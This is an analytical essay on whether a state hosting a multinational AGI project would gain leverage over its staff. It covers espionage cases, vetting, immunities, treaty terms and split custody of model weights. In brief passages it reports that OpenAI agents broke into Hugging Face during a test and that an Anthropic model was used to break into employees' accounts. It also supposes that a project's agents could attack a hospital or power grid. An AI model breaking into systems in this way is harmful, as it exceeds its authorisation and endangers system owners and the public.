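The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other AI companies had tightened checks on staff and applicants because they feared Chinese espionage. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI had also restricted which employees could see its most sensitive projects. Such restrictions are useful because a foreign service may approach an employee years after she passed a background check. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard for its most capable models was meant to withstand.

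A private company can verify degrees, past jobs and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Companies that want to know whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant therefore need the government's help.

Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, including parts of computer science, to get a certificate from its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can receive a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries are exempt. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, requires security checks of its staff. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. The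 visa rules apply to people entering the country, so another government cannot use them to vet staff at a laboratory in Britain or the United States.

Governments can also act informally. If the FBI tells a company that it has concerns about an applicant, the company can hire someone else without explaining why. The applicant may never learn that the FBI was involved, in which case she can't challenge its role in court.

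## Whether hosting a multinational AGI project would give a state special access to its people

The claim that a host state would have access to the people of a multinational AGI project that other members lack depends on five premises:

1. The host keeps lawful power over staff in everything outside their official acts.
2. Staff would hold what a state wants, such as unpublished methods, login credentials and access to the model weights.
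3. The host would use its powers to get these things, and not only against crime.
4. Other members could not get them by ordinary espionage.
5. No treaty terms could remove the host's advantage at a cost the members would accept.

No such project exists, so any answer is an inference from older international organisations and from the way governments now treat private AI companies.

### The host's power over private life

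If a project copied CERN's treaty terms, its host would keep ordinary legal power over its engineers' taxes, divorces and driving. If the project contracted its research out to companies, as Forethought proposes, most of the researchers would probably lack even functional immunity for their work.

The members could house all staff on a guarded site, much as the US Army did at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, so that less of their private lives fell under the host's policing. Staff would still have ties outside it, such as relatives, hospital appointments and children at school. The land would also still belong to the host, and any stronger legal protection would need the host's agreement.

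The host's power over employees' private lives gives it no right to the project's secrets, but it can give the host leverage over people who have access to them. Suppose a detective is investigating the tax return of an engineer who knows the password to the project's code. The detective has no right to read the code but can decide how hard to pursue the tax case, and the engineer will realise this without anyone making a threat.

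### What the staff would know

CERN's physicists know little that CERN does not intend to publish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains why an AI developer's staff are in a different position. It is about the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike stolen model weights, a stolen technique does not immediately give the thief a working model, but he can use it in every model he trains afterwards.

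Some of these techniques take up tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences, and the short ones can be among the most valuable. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Very roughly, then, a state that stole a year's worth of the best methods could do with one chip what previously took three. The advantage would not last, because other researchers would find some of the same methods themselves.

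The twenty specialists who advised the RAND team thought that attackers of every level, from amateurs to the strongest states, could easily exploit informants, careless talk and similar human weaknesses. The panel was small, and it judged what was feasible rather than counting actual thefts.

Employees of today's AI companies can see a lot of their employers' work. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, citing five unnamed people, reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the shared code does not contain the model weights.

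As the models have improved, their weights have become more worth stealing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model that July to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them had reached the shared code. A state with its own copy of such a model could carry out similar attacks without the developer's restrictions.

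RAND grades the security of AI systems from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, which is enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, guessed that companies were at levels 2 to 3 and that some of the most advanced were perhaps starting on level 4. Neither estimate rests on a public measurement, because none exists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and workforce, which take years to prepare.

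A careful project could give each person access to only a small part of its sensitive work. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI has restricted who can see its sensitive work and where staff may discuss it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this separation their main defence, but warn that the strictest levels would restrict researchers' travel and communication and slow their work.

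The leaders of a project racing its rivals would be tempted to relax such rules. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The premise therefore holds for any project that keeps secrets, though many employees would know only a fragment of what a state wanted.

### Protecting the project and spying on it

The United States would host half the computing power under the Forethought plan. In 2026 it began openly treating AI companies as a national security matter. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defence and intelligence bodies to help willing companies protect their technology, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Under the memorandum, intelligence agencies must also prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens American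 security or competitiveness.

A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, in the United States or elsewhere, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea when the industry objected.

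In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new body for AI policy, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. In November the Justice Department launched a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

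All of this is about protecting American companies from outsiders and doesn't show a government spying on a project it belongs to. A host that was also a leading member would have less reason to spy. If the United States had most of the votes, as in the Forethought plan, it could ask for a briefing instead. Spying would also risk breaking up the project if the other members found out.

The United States intercepted the United Nations' communications despite being a member. Protecting a project can also require much the same surveillance as spying on it. An intelligence service that wants to know whether a foreign engineer is passing secrets to her own government has to learn whom she meets, what she works on and whether she has debts. It can then use this information to warn the project or to recruit her.

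The host could also have leverage over the companies that do the work. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the June memorandum requires American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A company that depended on such contracts would find it harder to refuse when the government asked about one of its engineers on the joint project.

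A powerful host would therefore very likely monitor the project's foreign staff. Whether it would also press them for secrets is less certain, and depends on how much information it already receives as a member. A host with few votes, or one that distrusted the project's leadership, would have more to gain from pressing them.

### What other members could get by spying

A government can recruit a laboratory's staff without hosting the laboratory. American prosecutors accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of collecting private information about critics of the Saudi government. The U.S. Department of Justice said the evidence at Abouammo's trial showed that a Saudi official had bribed him. A jury found him guilty of acting as a foreign agent.

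Linwei Ding took AI secrets from Google while a Chinese company was paying him $14,800 a month. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) describes how he copied files into the Notes app on his computer, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Prosecutors said that a colleague swiped Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

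In a more recent case, which is still only an accusation, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in a room where executives discussed confidential research. The Indian Express reports from a court filing that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI company. Clayton cited the case as a warning about espionage but, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* points out, did not call it state-sponsored.

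An engineer's own government may have more power over her than the host state does. China now requires some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. It selects people by their importance to the country as well as by rank and employer. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that on 15 September 2026 China also introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

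Later that month Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. A researcher abroad whose husband and daughter could not leave China would be under more pressure from Beijing than from any host state.

Other members could therefore obtain much of what the host could, but less safely. FOX59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) reported that FBI agents had arrested Abouammo in Seattle, while Alzabarah and an alleged go-between were believed to be in Saudi Arabia, out of reach. The Saudi government had got its information but lost its sources inside the company. A host-state officer who makes the same approach in the same city can try someone else the following week.

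Hacking reduces the host state's advantage because the attacker does not have to be in the country. An outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details of its GPT-4 model, though OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems claimed to have reached Anthropic's internal discussions of sensitive model details, but Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

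Hosting the project would give a state greater, but not exclusive, access to the people working on it. The host could approach more of them, more often and at less risk, than other states could, and it would have most to gain with staff whose own governments had little leverage over them.

### Police protection, withdrawal and neutral hosts

A project would need the host's police. Google itself discovered Ding's copying, and a company investigator questioned him. He then resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing. Google could have dismissed him but needed the FBI to arrest him.

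The Alfozan case followed a similar course. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September and a second one in his bag on about 5 October. The FBI arrested him four days later. If a project's treaty barred such an arrest until a council of ambassadors had met, a guilty engineer could leave the country first.

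The threat includes violence as well as theft. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at a house in San Francisco and tried to set fire to a related business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*. Prosecutors allege he had come to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. An international organisation could hire guards, but it could not investigate a plot in another city.

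The other members could also withdraw their money, chips and engineers to punish a host that abused its position. This threat would work best early on, while the project still depended on those contributions. Once the host had the data centres and a powerful model in them, members who left might lose more than the host. They also could not take back methods the host had already learned.

A small neutral host such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, would have less use for what it learned, because a stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the thief could pass the method to someone better equipped, and a small state may depend on a larger one for its defence or trade.

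Neutrality has not always prevented such cooperation. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, at first jointly with West Germany's intelligence service. Through the company, it sold other governments devices that it could break. In 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993. A neutral host might therefore give a powerful friendly state access that it did not need itself, and might also be less able to protect the project against that state.

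### An engineer with a login

Suppose a project has its seat in a neutral city, under a treaty copied from CERN's 2004 Protocol. One of its engineers is South Korean and rents a flat near the site. She carries an electronic key that belongs to the project. The key and her password together give access to the code for one part of the training system and to a server that holds the weights.

Police arrest her at home over a suspected tax fraud. Functional immunity does not protect her, since her tax return has nothing to do with her work. The officers should leave the electronic key alone because it is the project's property. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, they must tell the South Korean consulate without delay if she asks them to. The Protocol does not require them to tell the project.

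The project may therefore continue to accept the employee's login while she is in custody. Local law may add to the pressure on her. In France, for example, it can be a crime to refuse to give the authorities the key to an encrypted device that may have been used for an offence. She could object that the project's password protects inviolable documents, but she would have to make that argument from custody, because only personal inviolability would have prevented her arrest.

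An intelligence service could tap a staff member's personal phone and put a microphone in her living room. Her immunity does not cover surveillance. The inviolability of documents should protect the files on her work laptop, but not a conversation with her husband about a frustrating day at work.

The best protection is a practical measure, such as giving staff electronic keys that work only on the project's own machines inside the site. The host state's intelligence service then cannot log in from an employee's flat with a stolen password, but it can still learn from her phone calls which colleague is unhappy or in debt.

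An immigration official might threaten a member of the project's staff by telling her that her husband's residence permit is "under review". The treaty helps most in this case, because the project can openly invoke the Protocol's exemption from immigration restrictions, which also covers her husband. The host would then have to rely on the security clause or breach the treaty.

The exemption need not cover permanent residents or contractors' engineers, and it does not cover a rule like the one the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic. The host could let a foreign employee keep her flat and permit but require a licence for her to access the model. To prevent this, the treaty would have to exempt the project's staff from the host's export controls when they use the project's own models.

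**An informant approach.** A friendly man who claims to work for the government offers to sort out a staff member's permit. In return, he asks only which training runs have failed recently. If the member states had also copied the CERN Convention's ban on influencing staff, his request would probably breach it. But he has put nothing in writing, and the host state will deny sending him.

No immunity can prevent this conversation. The engineer can refuse and report it, and she is more likely to do so if she trusts the project to help with the permit and not to suspend her for attracting attention. Limiting what she knows and what she can access alone reduces the damage if she agrees to help him.

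### Treaty terms and what they cost

The members could change these outcomes by negotiating better terms. The table applies seven of them to the engineer.

| Term | Arrest | Interception | Visa threat | Informant approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal inviolability | Stops it | Protects her home, if the treaty includes it | Little effect | No effect |
| Notice of detention | Lets the project disable her login | No effect | No effect | No effect |
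| Binding rulings on official acts | Can end a case about her work | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Narrower security clause | Removes one justification | Removes one justification | Limits expulsion | No effect |
| Joint vetting | No effect | No effect | Keeps the host from deciding her access alone | May reveal who is under pressure |
| Two host states | Limits how many people each host can hold | Adds a second service that may listen | May let her move to the other host | Limits how many people each host can approach |
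| Split custody | Reduces what the host gains | Reduces what the host gains | Reduces what the host gains | Reduces what the host gains |

The project's members could grant personal inviolability, the protection from arrest that diplomats have, to the few people who can approve copying the weights or change the security system. The host would probably want to exclude its own citizens and permanent residents, as France did in its agreement with the European Space Agency. That exclusion would leave out the staff over whom the host had the most influence.

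The drawback of inviolability is that staff could commit real crimes with impunity. If a protected engineer beat his wife or killed a cyclist while drunk, the police could not hold him unless the project waived his inviolability. The project would have a strong reason to delay the waiver, because he might be one of the few people who could keep the system running.

As a compromise, the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lets a state detain a foreign consul before trial, but only for a grave crime and by decision of a judge. A project could adopt this rule and also promise to waive its staff's protection within a day in cases of violence. The host would then have to persuade a judge before detaining staff. But it could still describe an ordinary disagreement about secrets as espionage, which is a grave crime in most countries, so the project's treaty would need a separate procedure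 for that charge.

A list of protected posts would also show every intelligence service who holds the most important keys.

**Notice of any detention.** The host would have to tell the project within, say, two hours of detaining a staff member, and let a project lawyer see her. The same rule should cover staff whom the police question as witnesses, or the host could avoid it by calling a detainee a witness. After Hicheur's arrest, his university was at first waiting for official confirmation of his name, and a project with secrets would need to know sooner.

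This is the least burdensome of the terms. Its drawback is that an accomplice inside the project might hear of the arrest and destroy evidence. The police could reduce that risk by telling one designated security officer and asking the project to preserve the suspect's files. If the suspect really was stealing secrets, the host would want her login disabled as much as the project would.

A standing panel of judges from several member states could decide quickly whether a charge against a staff member concerned official work, and the host's courts would have to follow the ruling. CERN's arbitration is too slow for this. Under the Protocol, if a state doesn't appoint its arbitrator, CERN must wait two months before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

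The hardest cases would concern staff who report to their own governments. The treaty could name an official channel for these reports, so that using it would count as part of an engineer's job but secretly passing files to an embassy would not. The host's courts would have to accept an outside panel's decision in a criminal case, which some constitutions might not allow. The panel would also need to see secret evidence, and a wrong decision could free a spy.

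A project's treaty could have a narrower security clause than CERN's open-ended ones. It could list the permitted measures, as France's agreement with ITER does, set an end date for each, and require the host to inform all the members.

A host would resist limits on its access to the project's staff, and with some reason. If OpenAI's test agents can break into another company, a joint project's agents could break into a hospital or power grid in the host country, and its government would want to act within minutes. The members could meet this concern by giving the host a broad power to cut off the project's electricity or network in an emergency, but no right to use the emergency as grounds for detaining engineers or copying their files. The government would still want to question the engineers who knew what had gone wrong, so the clause should oblige the project to make them available.

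RAND's strictest security levels include vetting to government standards, which a project might not be able to do without a government's help. If only the host helped, it would gain a file on every applicant and an informal veto over hiring. A board from several member states could instead decide whom to clear, using information from each applicant's home state.

Vetting the project's staff would be slow. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites American government auditors who found that even the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. A check involving several governments would probably take longer.

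Sharing an applicant's file among governments could also do harm. The file might list her debts, affairs and foreign relatives, and any government that read it would learn how to put pressure on her. Her home state could instead send the board only a yes or no, but it could then approve its own agents and reject political opponents. A reasonable compromise would be to let a small staff employed by the project hold the files and give governments only the result.

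The project could divide its staff and machines between two host states, so that neither state's police could reach everyone. This works only if the hosts do not share what they collect. Britain and the United States, for instance, share so much intelligence that dividing a project between them would add little protection from either.

Two hosts would also mean two intelligence services, two sets of laws and a second site to guard. Staff would travel and send data between the sites, so there would be more to intercept. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the related possibility that an American-led allied project could, once security was good enough, transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. The members would then have little reason to spy on staff to get the weights, but thieves would have many more copies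 to target.

**Split custody.** The project could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people in different countries. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this without giving any of them part of the key itself. Call the number of holders *n* and the number needed to open the weights *k*:

1. A computer chooses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret key.
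2. It gives each holder one point on the curve.
3. Any *k* points determine the curve, and therefore the key. With one point fewer, every possible key remains equally likely, so the holders have learned nothing.

Let *h* be the number of holders the host can reach. The host cannot open the weights alone if *h* is smaller than *k*. The other members also want to be able to open them if the host detains everyone it can reach, so *n* − *h* must be at least *k*. With the nine founding members Forethought names and its two-thirds rule, *n* is nine and *k* is six, so no more than three holders could live in the host country.

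With split custody of the weights, neither the host nor a staff member's home state could obtain them by pressuring that person alone. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, so the engineers who maintain the machines it runs on need separate controls. Split custody also wouldn't protect the methods that staff know.

It also makes the project slower and more fragile. If security staff have to repair a fault at night and cannot find six holders, the system stays down or someone uses an emergency override, which a hostile service would then try to obtain. Dividing up the work also reduces safety, because a researcher who sees only one part of a training run may not notice that the whole model is behaving dangerously.

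Even together, these terms would not remove the host's advantage. Notice of detention and split custody seem worthwhile in almost any version of the project, but wide personal inviolability does not, because it would protect far more ordinary offenders than victims of espionage. The fifth premise is therefore right about the host's access to what people know, but too pessimistic about the weights.

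The members would need to settle the terms early. An amendment to CERN's Protocol takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If an AGI project adopted the same rule, the host could block any improvement to the terms once the project had started.

### Rules the project could make for itself

Some protections do not need the host's consent. The project could make logins work only from its own buildings and only during a shift. An engineer who was absent without explanation would then have no working access for anyone to exploit. Staff could travel with empty laptops and get their usual ones back when they returned.

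The project could also handle permits, leases and tax returns for its staff, and lend them money in an emergency. Intelligence officers would then have fewer problems they could offer to solve. Staff would lose some privacy, because the project would learn about their debts and family troubles, and a dishonest administrator could sell the information.

The most useful measure would be a rule on approaches by any government, including the engineer's own. An engineer who was approached would report the contact to a small office with staff from several member states. She would keep her job and pay while the office investigated, and receive a lawyer if she needed one. If the office found that one service was approaching many employees, it would inform the council. If that service was the host's, the host could still deny the approaches, but it would have to do so to the governments whose engineers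 it had tried to recruit.
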